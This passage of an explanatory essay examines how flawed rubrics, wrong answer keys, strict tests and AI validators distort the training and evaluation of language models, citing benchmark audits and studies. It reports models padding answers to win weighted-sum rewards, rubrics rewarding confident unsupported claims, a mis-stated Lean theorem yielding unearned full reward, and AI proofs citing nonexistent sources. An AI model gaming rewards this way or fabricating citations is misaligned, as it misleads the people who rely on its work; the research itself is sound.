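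In the severe case, the bank offers unlimited credit. Each further unit of growth adds 4 to the owner's utility but costs twice as much cash as the unit before. The proxy, growth, rises in every row of the table. Utility also rises for the first few rows, then falls without limit. The owner would see both improving at first and would have no warning of the fall.

The compactness condition matters too. If utility were simply growth plus cash, g + c, and the constraint were g + c ≤ 20, the agent could turn all the cash into growth and go deeply into debt while utility stayed at 20. Omitting an attribute is dangerous only when gains in the listed attributes no longer make up for its loss.

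Rubrics do not fit the theorem exactly. A rubric of yes-or-no criteria has a maximum score, and a model that has reached it gains nothing by sacrificing more of an omitted quality. Developers also stop training long before optimisation is complete, and some omitted qualities do not compete with the listed ones. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that every incomplete rubric does serious harm. It does show that a long list offers no protection by itself, because omitting one attribute of a thousand is enough to meet the theorem's conditions.

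A complete list would not guarantee safety either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends this framework to proxies that include every attribute people care about, and identifies conditions under which optimising them can still end in catastrophe. The result shows that complete but dangerous proxies can exist, but leaves open how often a developer would produce one.

### Why errors among the best answers matter most

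A rubric can be wrong about half of all answers and still train a model well, as long as those are the worse half. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives this for the common form of reinforcement learning that penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. A smaller penalty strength, β, allows stronger optimisation.

They assume that the true quality of the untrained model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that rubric scores have the same distribution. Let q(u) be the true quality of the answers that get the rubric score u. The trained model's average true quality is then a weighted average of q(u), with weights w(u):

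$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,w(u)\,du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

When β is small, the weight grows very quickly with the score, so answers with high scores dominate the average.

With β = 0.05, training on a perfect rubric raises average quality from 0.50 to 0.95. Training on a rubric that ranks the worse half of answers in reverse order also raises it to 0.95, because the trained model almost never produces those answers. A rubric that instead reverses the better half misranks the same number of answers, but training on it raises the average only to 0.55.

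Missing criteria are likely to cause errors of this harmful type. A poor answer fails several of the listed criteria, but two very good answers may meet them all and tie. Only criteria the writer left out could then separate them. As the model improves, more of its answers meet every listed criterion, and a rubric that was adequate at the start of training becomes less informative.

Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote from prompts alone. The answer that GPT-4.1 itself preferred scored higher under these rubrics in 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model, but in only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. The researchers counted ties as errors, so the lower figure does not mean that the worse answer usually scored higher.

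To fix this, they showed GPT-4.1 two strong answers, asked what distinguished them and turned the difference into a criterion. In one medical case, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a requirement to mention that the patient needed urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Four such comparisons per prompt raised accuracy on the stronger pairs to only 49.2%.

Training with the revised rubrics also produced better models. On health questions, Zhang and colleagues measured how often a trained model's answers beat those of Qwen3-8B. The rate was 21.7% with the original rubrics and 22.4% with rubrics revised after one comparison of merely good answers. It rose to 31.4% after four comparisons of strong answers, and to 34.4% when the strong answers came from a more varied set of models. Over-optimisation also set in later with the revised rubrics.

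GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, so these win rates cannot reveal flaws that it misses. The score on *HealthBench*, whose criteria come from physicians, also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351. This makes it less likely that the models only learned GPT-4.1's preferences.

These results are more encouraging than Ye and Benton's, where showing outputs to the rubric writer hardly helped. Zhang and colleagues used answers from models stronger than the one in training, while Ye and Benton used answers from the model in training. The tasks also differed, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. If the method depends on strong answers, it will be hardest to use on tasks where no one can yet produce them.

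### Penalties and failure clauses

Rubric writers can also list what an answer must not do, but an ordinary penalty is weak protection when the score is a weighted sum. A three-point penalty can be offset by meeting three minor criteria worth one point each, and training rewards a model for finding such criteria.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes a stronger version called ProRubric. A model sorts the criteria for each prompt into two to five groups, and a group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels all of the group's credit.

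The experiments trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to score its answers in two ways. Coverage is the score on *HealthBench*'s case-specific criteria, which resemble the criteria used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
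|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped so that all must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but more than halved appropriateness. In the test case of the feverish baby, the model trained on the weighted sum wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text. The ProRubric model wrote about half as many characters and met both criteria.

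Mahmoud and colleagues had seen a similar reversal in their experiments and attributed it to rubrics that left important failures unspecified. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the reversal more to the weighted sum, because grouping the same criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it.

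The two explanations are compatible. The weighted sum rewarded the model for adding easy material, and no criterion penalised it for burying the important advice under that material. Changing the formula reduced the reward for padding, but the missing criterion still mattered.

Failure clauses penalize the faults they name. When the experimenters added an unnecessary high-risk test to existing answers, the weighted-sum reward rose by 0.3 points, while the ProRubric reward fell by 5.8. The clauses had a much smaller effect on the trained model, raising appropriateness by 2.3 points, about as much as results varied between training runs. Even with them, the model's appropriateness score remained well below the 54.1 it had before training, although the model covered more of what the case-specific criteria required.

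A rubric writer can add clauses as new faults appear in the outputs. This works for forgotten and unforeseen criteria, as long as the writer notices the fault before the model has learned it too thoroughly. But the doctor of 1960 would not have written a clause against aspirin, even after reading the answers. A general clause against "any serious error" would leave the judge to decide what counts as one, so it would catch the aspirin only if the judge knew that recommending it was a serious error, which the doctor did not know.

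## Reference answers and criteria that are wrong

The doctor of 1960 might even have required aspirin in the rubric. Every answer that left it out would then lose marks, so a model trained on the rubric would learn to recommend aspirin. A false reference answer has the same effect. On questions with a single correct answer, people usually call the reference answer a key.

### The arithmetic of a wrong key

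Suppose a test has 100 questions and 10 of the reference answers are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly scores 90. To score 96, a model must give the same wrong answer as the reference on at least 6 questions.

Wrong reference answers matter little while a model is weak, but they matter more as it improves. Suppose 10 of a test's 100 reference answers are wrong, and a model's answers never happen to match them. A model that can solve half of the questions loses 45 points on the 90 sound ones and 10 on the rest, so the wrong reference answers account for 18% of its lost points. A model that can solve 95% loses only 4.5 points through its own errors, so the same 10 points make up 69% of its total loss. A developer who studies the stronger model's lost points to find its weaknesses will mostly find mistakes in the reference answers.

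In training, the effect of a wrong reference answer depends on how often the model gives that same answer. If the model answers a question correctly 16 times, all 16 answers score 0, and GRPO, which scores answers relative to each other, provides no training signal. But if one of the 16 matches the wrong reference, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the 15 correct answers about −0.26. With a correct reference, the advantages would be the same size but with opposite signs.

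A model that improves gets less and less out of the sound prompts, because it answers them correctly every time. If p is the chance that any one answer is right, the chance that a group of 16 contains both right and wrong answers is

$$1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 prompts, 100 of them with wrong keys. It assumes the model gives the writer's wrong answer 2% of the time on those 100.

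| Chance of a right answer on a sound prompt | Sound prompts that teach something | Wrong-key prompts that teach the mistake | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 900 | 28 | 3% |
| 90% | 733 | 28 | 4% |
| 99% | 134 | 28 | 17% |
| 99.9% | 14 | 28 | 66% |

The 2% figure is invented, and a very strong model might make the mistake less often. But a model may well be prone to a mistake that an expert made, and each time training rewards the mistake, it becomes more common.

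The reason the keys are wrong also affects what the model learns. Typing errors have no pattern, so a model can learn them only by memorising prompts it sees repeatedly, and they will not affect its answers to new questions. A writer's false belief is worse because it repeats the same mistake across many prompts. If the writer thinks aspirin is right for every feverish child, the model can learn that as a rule.

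### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of about 2,500 questions that academic experts wrote to be as hard as possible for AI systems. In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for biology, published an audit titled *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. FutureHouse used an AI agent to search the scientific literature for evidence on the text-only questions in those two subjects, and human experts then checked a sample. FutureHouse estimated that peer-reviewed evidence directly contradicted 29% of the answers (±3.7 percentage points).

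One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The reference answer is oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists had made only a few atoms of it, and each lasted about a millisecond. FutureHouse objected that such atoms hardly count as part of the Earth's matter, and that oganesson is probably not a gas.

FutureHouse did not help create the exam, so its audit was independent, though it had built the agent that did the first pass. The exam's organisers later had experts review a similar subset and reported that the experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The two figures probably differ because one group of reviewers defined errors more strictly than the other. Both figures apply only to the subsets reviewed.

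The way the organisers chose questions helps explain such high error rates. They accepted only questions that leading models had failed, and a model is nearly always marked wrong on a question with a wrong answer key. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models can solve 70% of the others. The filter removes 665 sound questions and keeps 285, along with all 50 of the wrong ones. The error rate rises from 5% to 15%. If the models can solve 90% of the sound questions, it rises to 34%. A developer who drops training prompts that a model already answers well, to save computing time, raises the share of wrong keys in the same way.

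### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours to solve. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted them for Epoch AI, a research organisation. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a single integer, so a judge's leniency can't affect the grade.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. The corrected version came out a month later. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12.

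If correct solutions earned no credit on any of those 147 problems, a perfect solver would have scored only 58% on the old version. The real ceiling may have been higher, since a solver could still have reached the expected answer despite some of the errors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical, and reports that models rank much as before on the new version but all score higher. Claude Fable 5, then the leading model, scored 87% on the three easier tiers.

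GPT-5.5's scores allow a rough estimate of how much the errors lowered one model's result. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 35.4% on the old Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports about 75% on the corrected Tier 4, for which Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 problems. If GPT-5.5 could solve 75% of the 31 untouched problems and none of the 19 faulty ones, it would have scored about 46% on the old version. On these assumptions, the errors explain most of the gap. The rest may come from different test settings, because the later result used Epoch AI's own set-up with maximum reasoning effort.

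Epoch AI audited its own benchmark, which OpenAI funded and part of which only OpenAI can access, so the audit was not independent. Outsiders cannot repeat it because all but twelve of the problems are private. But Epoch AI had little reason to exaggerate the result, which was embarrassing for it.

Stable rankings are reassuring for someone comparing models, because every strong model loses the same point when the answer key is wrong. This does not help in training, where a wrong key scores a model's incorrect answers to a prompt above its correct ones.

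### Tests that reject correct solutions

A wrong answer key rejects the right answer and accepts a wrong one, while an overly strict test rejects some right answers but accepts no wrong ones. Precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that are accepted) distinguish these faults. Both are zero for a wrong key. If 60 of 100 programs work and a strict test accepts 30 of those and no others, its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%.

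The main fault of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems, is that some of its tests are too strict. The model edits a real project's code to fix a bug from a description, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024 by having software developers screen the original benchmark for unfair tests and vague descriptions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

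The audit found faults in 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark even if the 362 unaudited problems have none. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular implementation. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description did not mention. One set of tests, for the code-checking tool Pylint, imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gave the function another name would fail.

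A model cannot work out such a name from the description, but it can remember it from training, and OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems there. Strict tests therefore helped models that knew the original programmer's solution, much as a wrong answer key helps models that share its writer's mistake. Code still has to work to pass, though, so a model trained on these tests learns arbitrary habits more than falsehoods.

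OpenAI had an interest in finding fault with these tests because its own models had lost points on them. It also looked only at problems that o3 tended to fail, so it could find tests that reject good code but was unlikely to find tests that accept bad code. OpenAI had the same interest in finding fault when it later audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that Scale AI built.

Verifiers for open mathematical problems can be too strict as well. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the organisers of one benchmark of such problems withdrew two of them in July 2026 because the verifiers might have missed correct solutions.

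Rubrics contain both faults, and they are harder to tell apart there. In Dixit and Hosseini's study of *HealthBench Professional*, a majority of five AI judges labelled 55.9% of the physicians' criteria "misaligned or rigid". This label covers criteria that build in a false assumption as well as criteria that are just narrower than the question requires. Like their count of missing criteria, the figure is a rough guide at best.

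Dixit and Hosseini found firmer evidence on criteria that bundle several requirements. When a criterion is worded "at least one of the following", an answer that meets one of four requirements gets full marks. They split these criteria into separate items with equal shares of the points and had GPT-5.4 regrade the same answers. Scores on the affected conversations fell by 15.9 points, but the ranking of six models did not change. They note that the physicians may have wanted full marks for meeting one requirement, in which case the original scores were right.

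### When the model's answer is better than the reference

A reference answer can be free of errors and still be worse than the answer under review. *HealthBench*, which OpenAI published in 2025, included a comparison in which physicians wrote answers to some of the benchmark's health conversations. One group worked without AI, and other groups could see answers from OpenAI's models and tried to improve on them.

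Physicians who started from model answers improved on those from September 2024 models but did not improve overall on those from April 2025 models. Physicians without AI scored below both groups of models.

An AI judge marked all the answers against physicians' criteria. This method tends to favour thorough replies, and physicians do not normally write long chat messages to patients, so the result does not show that the models were better doctors. It still undermines using a physician's answer as the standard for a newer model, because a judge that deducts points for every departure from that answer will penalise some of the model's improvements.

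Other physicians had written the criteria by which the models won the comparison, so physicians as a group could still say what a good answer needed when individual physicians could no longer write a better one. A rubric may therefore remain useful after a reference answer by the same person no longer is.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) studied how much the quality of the reference matters. People labelled 1,200 model responses as correct or incorrect. Some of the responses were to questions from BFF-Bench, a new business and finance question set. One question asks for a comparison of three methods a company can use to report its stake in another company. AI judges then graded the same responses with different references or none.

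Without a reference, a judge could agree well with the human labels overall but still do poorly on questions it could not answer itself. Correct references written by people helped on those questions. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed more closely with the human labels when given good human-written references than GPT-4o did when given model-written ones. Model-written references are least likely to be correct on the questions where the judge most needs help.

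On a familiar question, a judge may accept a correct answer even if the reference is wrong. *Judging Against the Reference* found that judges tend to disregard such references. On an unfamiliar question, the judge has no basis for rejecting the reference, so it will probably follow the wrong reference when grading. Wrong references are therefore likely to do the most harm on the hardest questions, where writers also make the most mistakes.

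### Questions with no supportable answer

Some questions have no answer that the evidence supports. The best reply is to say so, but a writer who assumes every question has an answer will write a rubric that rewards giving one.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces 169 tasks of this type. Each contains a few documents and a question that presses for a firm conclusion the documents cannot support. Some questions rest on a false premise, some ask for a complete list that nobody could compile, and some depend on documents that contradict each other. For each task, Qin and colleagues also wrote a "certificate" that records which claims the evidence permits and which it rules out.

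The documents in one task come from a 2022 review of ivermectin as a treatment for COVID-19. The review found no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about patients in hospital. The answer must give a single probability that ivermectin prevents the outcomes in question, to one decimal place and without hedging.

A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric for this task. One criterion gives full marks for stating a 0.0% probability of prevention, because no trial exists. But a lack of trials leaves the probability unknown and does not show that a drug has no effect. Under this rubric, an answer that confidently stated 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, which explained that the documents provide no such probability, scored 36.

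Qin and colleagues had eleven models write rubrics from the question and documents alone, with no hint that the question might be unanswerable. They counted a rubric as exploited if an adversarial answer made an unsupported claim and scored at least as high as the honest answer. On 150 of the tasks, the share of rubrics exploited ranged from 8% for those written by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those written by GPT-5.4-mini.

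How often rubrics failed depended heavily on why the question was unanswerable. Among three Claude models, 52% to 60% of rubrics failed when the evidence was insufficient, and none failed when the question rested on a false premise. A false premise is easier to catch because the documents openly contradict it, while insufficient evidence requires the writer to notice that something is missing.

Qin and colleagues also selected 45 hard tasks on which rubrics had often failed. Even the best model's rubrics failed on 36% of them, while rubrics that Qin and colleagues derived from the certificates failed on none. This suggests that a writer who knows what the evidence allows can write a rubric that rewards honesty. But the test is not independent, because the model that judged whether answers were honest relied on the same certificates.

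A single generic rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers failed on 64% of the hard tasks, and seven of the eleven models did no better. Qin and colleagues suggest that a specific criterion, such as one that requires a number, can steer an answer directly to the unsupported claim. Reminding three models to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat, but the best of them still failed on 22% of the hard tasks and the worst on 49%.

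These rates depend on which model checks the answers. Qin and colleagues tested three such verifiers on the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores. The measured failure rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other two verifiers flagged every answer that Opus 5 flagged. The main results also used Opus 5, so their range of 8% to 26% may be too low. But no humans labeled these answers, so the study does not show which verifier was most accurate.

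The certificates had errors too. An early version of one, for a question about whether vitamin D reduces mortality, accepted a flat "no" although the evidence was inconclusive. The ivermectin rubric had the same mistake, which is the kind Qin and colleagues were building their benchmark to detect. They tightened the certificate after a calibration test exposed the problem. Later, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected three of the "honest" answers that served as the standard. On inspection, two omitted something the certificate required, and the third attributed a figure to the wrong source.

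Rubrics did much better in a small test without adversarial answers. Qin and colleagues took 18 of the hard tasks and had a Claude Sonnet model answer each one five times without seeing the rubric. For 5 tasks, none of the answers was honest. For the other 13, the highest-scoring answer was always honest. This suggests that a faulty rubric can still pick out an honest answer from a few ordinary ones. The study did not test training, which puts much more pressure on a rubric than choosing among five answers does.

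### Who can repair a key

One could reply that all this calls for better audits. Reviewers found the errors in FrontierMath, and Epoch AI corrected them. A developer could have training data reviewed and corrected in the same way.

The strength of this reply depends on who did the repairs. FutureHouse could check chemistry answers against published literature. Engineers could read the description of a bug and see that it never mentioned `get_annotation`. The mathematicians who reviewed FrontierMath were working on problems with definite answers and had AI systems to help them. In each case, someone could recognise the error once they saw it. These audits are good evidence that experts make many mistakes on tasks within their competence, but they do not show that anyone could find the mistakes in a rubric for a task beyond that competence.

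Something also has to prompt a review. OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified after the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and its engineers looked at problems that a strong model kept failing. The error in the ivermectin rubric is visible because Qin and colleagues had prepared an honest answer that scored badly. In both cases, a capable solver disagreed with the writer. When the model and the writer make the same mistake, the model scores well, so nobody has a reason to check.

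Errors can last even in public problems. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a nonsensical formula in the first of the benchmark's public sample problems. Few training prompts get as many expert readers as these samples, which Epoch AI had published so that mathematicians could judge how hard the benchmark was, yet apparently nobody had reported the fault before. The problem's author confirmed it, although he thought it went too far to call the whole problem nonsense.

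Developers could have AI systems do more of the checking, as Epoch AI did. But *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves a limit on a related method, which combines many AI verdicts with a few expert labels to measure a model's accuracy. If the AI judge is no more accurate than the model, no method of correcting the judge's biases can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. The proof does not cover correcting individual answer keys, but the practical difficulty is similar, because someone has to settle cases where the AI reviewer and the key disagree.

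The main obstacle to catching ordinary errors is the expert time required. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 40,000 prompts, and having an expert check each rubric once, at 15 minutes each, would take 10,000 hours. Sending experts only the answer keys that several strong models dispute would take much less time and would probably catch most typing errors and careless slips. It would miss errors that the models share with the writer, and it would not help on questions where the experts cannot tell whether the key or the models are right.

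## Problems whose answers nobody knows

An unsolved problem has no answer key, but a developer can still have a program test the proposed answers, have specialists read them, or have AI judges called validators decide which ones are worth passing on. Programs are the most reliable but can test few kinds of answers, while validators can screen almost any answer but make many mistakes.

### Screening answers with AI validators

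The fullest study of screening is the Stanford-led *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which started with about three million unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. It kept only questions that were at least two years old, had many views and votes, and had no answers at all. Language models then removed questions that seemed vague, easy or impossible to answer objectively, and human reviewers chose the final 500.

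Most of these questions are about science, including mathematics, but some ask for things like the title of a book whose plot the asker only half remembers. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some of the questions may be unsolved only because nobody paid them much attention.

Their validators combine three checks:

- Cycle consistency: the validator works out from the answer what the question must have been, then compares that with the real question.
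- Facts and logic: it looks for factual mistakes, arithmetic errors and faulty reasoning.
- Correctness: it judges whether the answer is accurate and complete.

In the main version, a model makes each check three times, reconsidering its verdict each time, and the answer moves on to the next check only if all three verdicts are favourable. Nie and colleagues designed the validators to rule out wrong answers, not to establish that an answer is right. They therefore put precision ahead of recall and accepted that a strict validator would reject some correct answers.

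Measuring either one requires questions with known answers. Nie and colleagues used 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and hid the reference answers from the validators. Five models each answered 100 of the questions. The published percentages imply that about 65 of the 500 answers (13%) were correct.

| Validator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 13% | 91% |
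| o3, simple prompt | 21% | 78% |
| o3, each check once | 24% | 42% |
| o3, each check three times | 31% | 34% |
| o3, each check five times | 26% | 25% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each check three times, both must accept | 40% | 25% |

With a simple prompt, Claude accepted about 445 of the 500 answers, and 13% of those were correct, the same share as in the whole set. Its approval was therefore almost no evidence that an answer was correct. The best validator accepted about 40 answers, of which 16 were correct, and rejected the other 49 correct ones. Its true precision may be a little higher, because some of the exam's reference answers are wrong.

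The best validator gave the right verdict on 85% of answers, but rejecting every answer would have scored 87%. The same problem weakens the study's evidence that models are better at checking hard answers than at producing them. The model o3 answered about 20% of the exam questions correctly and judged other models' answers with 65% accuracy, but if roughly four in five of those answers were wrong, rejecting all of them would have been about 80% accurate.

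Nie and colleagues then had eight models attempt the 500 unsolved questions. On 144 of them, at least one answer passed the validator. Specialists or the people who had posted the questions checked answers to 91 of the 144 and found a correct answer to 10. Many of the wrong answers cited works that do not exist. The validator missed these because it used reasoning models rather than models that specialise in web search.

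Ten of the 91 checked questions, or 11%, had a correct answer, but the checked questions are not a random sample. Reviewers find it easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right, so they finished more of the wrong ones. Across all 144 questions, the share would be 7% if none of the 53 unchecked questions had a correct answer and 44% if all of them did.

Little is known about the validator's recall on unsolved questions. Reviewers checked every answer from four models to a sample of 25 questions, including those the validator had rejected. They found no correct answers among the rejected ones, but the whole sample contained only one correct answer.

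Validators were not reliable enough to rank models either. Nie and colleagues had six validators of varying strength rank five models on the exam questions, and four of the models came first under at least one validator. The strongest validator produced the correct order, but on unsolved questions nobody would know which validator's ranking was correct. Simple validators also tended to overrate their own answers and those of models from the same developer, although the full set of checks removed most of this bias.

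For this reason, Nie and colleagues built a public website where people can review the answers that pass. It seems to have attracted little activity. In May 2026, the UQ site still listed GPT-5 with no solved questions, and in June the only news on its home page, *About Unsolved Questions*, was the paper's release in August 2025. This probably reflects the supply of volunteer reviewers more than the ability of newer models.

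### When few answers are right

If right answers are rare, most of the answers a validator accepts can be wrong even when its error rates are fairly low. Suppose 2% of 10,000 answers are right, and a validator accepts 80% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. It accepts 160 of the 200 right answers and 980 of the 9,800 wrong ones, so only 14% of the answers it accepts are right.

In general, if π is the share of answers that are right, t is the share of right answers that the validator accepts and f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

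$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table keeps t at 80% and varies the other two.

| Share of answers that are right | Precision if the validator accepts 10% of wrong answers | Precision if it accepts 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 99% |
| 10% | 47% | 90% |
| 2% | 14% | 62% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 14% |

This effect may explain much of why precision in the Stanford study fell from 40% on exam questions to 11% on unsolved ones. The best validator accepted about 25% of right answers and 5.5% of wrong ones. At those rates, precision would be 11% if 2.7% of the answers were right, which is plausible for questions this hard.

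Requiring several validators to agree can greatly raise precision if their errors are independent, but errors rarely are. In the example with 2% right answers, a second validator with independent errors would raise precision from 14% to 57%, and a third would raise it to 91%. But when Nie and colleagues had o3 repeat each check five times instead of three, precision fell from 31% to 26%. Adding Gemini as a second validator raised it to 40%, presumably because the two models had fewer mistakes in common than repeated runs of o3 did.

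Even at 14% precision, screening saves specialists a lot of work. To find one right answer, they would have to read about 7 screened answers instead of about 50 unscreened ones, though screening discards a fifth of the right answers. The validator's approval is much less suitable as a reward, because 86% of the rewarded answers would be wrong at the start of training. That share could then grow, because the model would learn to write the kind of wrong answer that the validator accepts.

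### Answers a program can test

Not knowing the answer does little harm when a program can test it. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a fifth power is never the sum of fewer than five positive fifth powers. No one found an exception for almost two centuries. In 1966 Lander and Parkin used a computer to find this one:

$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5$$

The equation 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵ disproves Euler's sum of powers conjecture, and anyone can confirm that both sides equal 61,917,364,224. The person who writes the test needs to understand the conjecture but doesn't need to know whether it is true or where to look for an exception. The test doesn't depend on how the answer was found, so it works equally well on answers from a system far more capable than its writer.

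GRPO learns almost nothing from a reward that almost no attempt earns. The test itself can also be faulty. Concern about this led organisers to withdraw the two open problems that Adamczewski and Bloom mention in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Such faults are hard to catch in advance because nobody has a solution to try the test on.

Many open problems also have no answer that a program can test directly. A program can disprove a claim about all numbers by finding one counterexample, but it cannot prove the claim by testing examples. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted only 78 counterexamples among them. Most of the others were general proofs.

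### Formal proofs and the statements they prove

A formal proof breaks a general argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. Lean is a widely used language and checker for such proofs.

Formal checking can settle cases that human readers struggle with. In 2013, the mathematician Harald Helfgott claimed to have proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired argument ran to more than 500 pages. A computer had verified a formal version by 10 November 2026, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI.

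Writing formal proofs used to be slow, specialised work, but AI systems became much better at it in 2026. In May, Meta claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but the results were full of errors. In early September, a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using about 13 million lines of code. Experts concluded that it had worked. By November, Anthropic said it could do the same in 30 hours.

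The start-up Axiom Math formalised the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which is spread over tens of thousands of pages and which no single person had fully understood. Axiom reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all apparently minor and correctable.

A proof checker certifies only that the formal statement is true, given the definitions and axioms it uses. Someone still has to judge whether that statement expresses the intended problem.

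The twin prime conjecture shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the problem it is meant to express. The conjecture claims that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 5 and 7 do, and people can state it without knowing how to prove it. Suppose a writer formalises it as "there are infinitely many pairs of different primes p and q for which (p − q)² ≤ 4". In ordinary arithmetic this is correct, because the only extra pair it allows is 2 and 3, which doesn't affect whether there are infinitely many.

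But natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines 3 − 101 as 0 when both are natural numbers. The primes 3 and 101 then satisfy the condition, and so does 3 with any larger prime. Since there are infinitely many primes, the statement has a very short proof, and Lean would correctly accept it. A model in training would get full reward for solving a famous open problem that it hadn't solved. The proof would be valid, so a reader who checked only the proof would miss the mistake in the statement.

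A statement is usually much shorter than its proof. One paper in OpenAI's October release claims a major advance on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the primes are distributed. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function from Lean's shared mathematical library. Leech and colleagues conclude that there is little risk that the statement is misleading. The risk is greater for problems that need new or elaborate definitions, because a reader must check every definition the statement depends on.

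### Proofs that specialists read

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, provides the best record of what it takes for specialists to check AI-written proofs. The mathematicians who contribute its problems have already solved them but have not published the proofs, so the AI systems cannot look them up. Grading is still hard because a correct proof can look quite different from the contributor's.

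In the first round, *First Proof* (2026), the organisers posted ten research questions and kept the answers encrypted until 13 February. They left the mathematical community to discuss the submissions informally. Some solutions proved nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. OpenAI submitted ten attempts and said, after expert feedback, that six had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

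The organisers then arranged formal refereeing.

| Round | Who checked the proofs | Time spent checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Mathematicians in informal online discussion | No fixed period | Publicly available models offered proofs for all ten problems, and two held up |
| June 2026 | 30 specialists, with two or three on each solution | A two-day meeting, then final decisions by the editors within days | At least one of four systems solved 7 of the 10 problems |
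| October 2026 | 30 specialists | A two-day meeting, with results five days later | At least one of five systems solved each of the 10 problems, and the best system solved 9 |

The June round produced 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) hid from the referees which system had written each solution. The referees rated each one as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. When referees were unsure whether a mathematical error was minor, the organisers told them to pass the solution if they would trust a competent colleague to fix the error without checking the correction themselves.

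The referees found mistakes that are easy to miss in a quick read. One solution relied on a false lemma, which the referees disproved with an explicit counterexample. The solution presented the lemma as a consequence of published work, but the cited sources did not seem to contain it. In general, AI systems wrote out the routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". Such a proof could easily fool a judge that rewards thoroughness.

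Specialist readers can also recognise an answer that a reference would not have covered. One system solved a problem about random fluctuations in a heat equation using a new approach that differed from the contributors' proof and impressed the referees.

The contributors already knew the answers, which gave the referees an advantage they would not have on an open problem. For example, one problem was to determine whether a certain mathematical structure exists. It does, so when a system tried to prove that it doesn't, the proof had to contain an error. On an open problem, referees would have to find the faulty step without knowing in advance that there was one.

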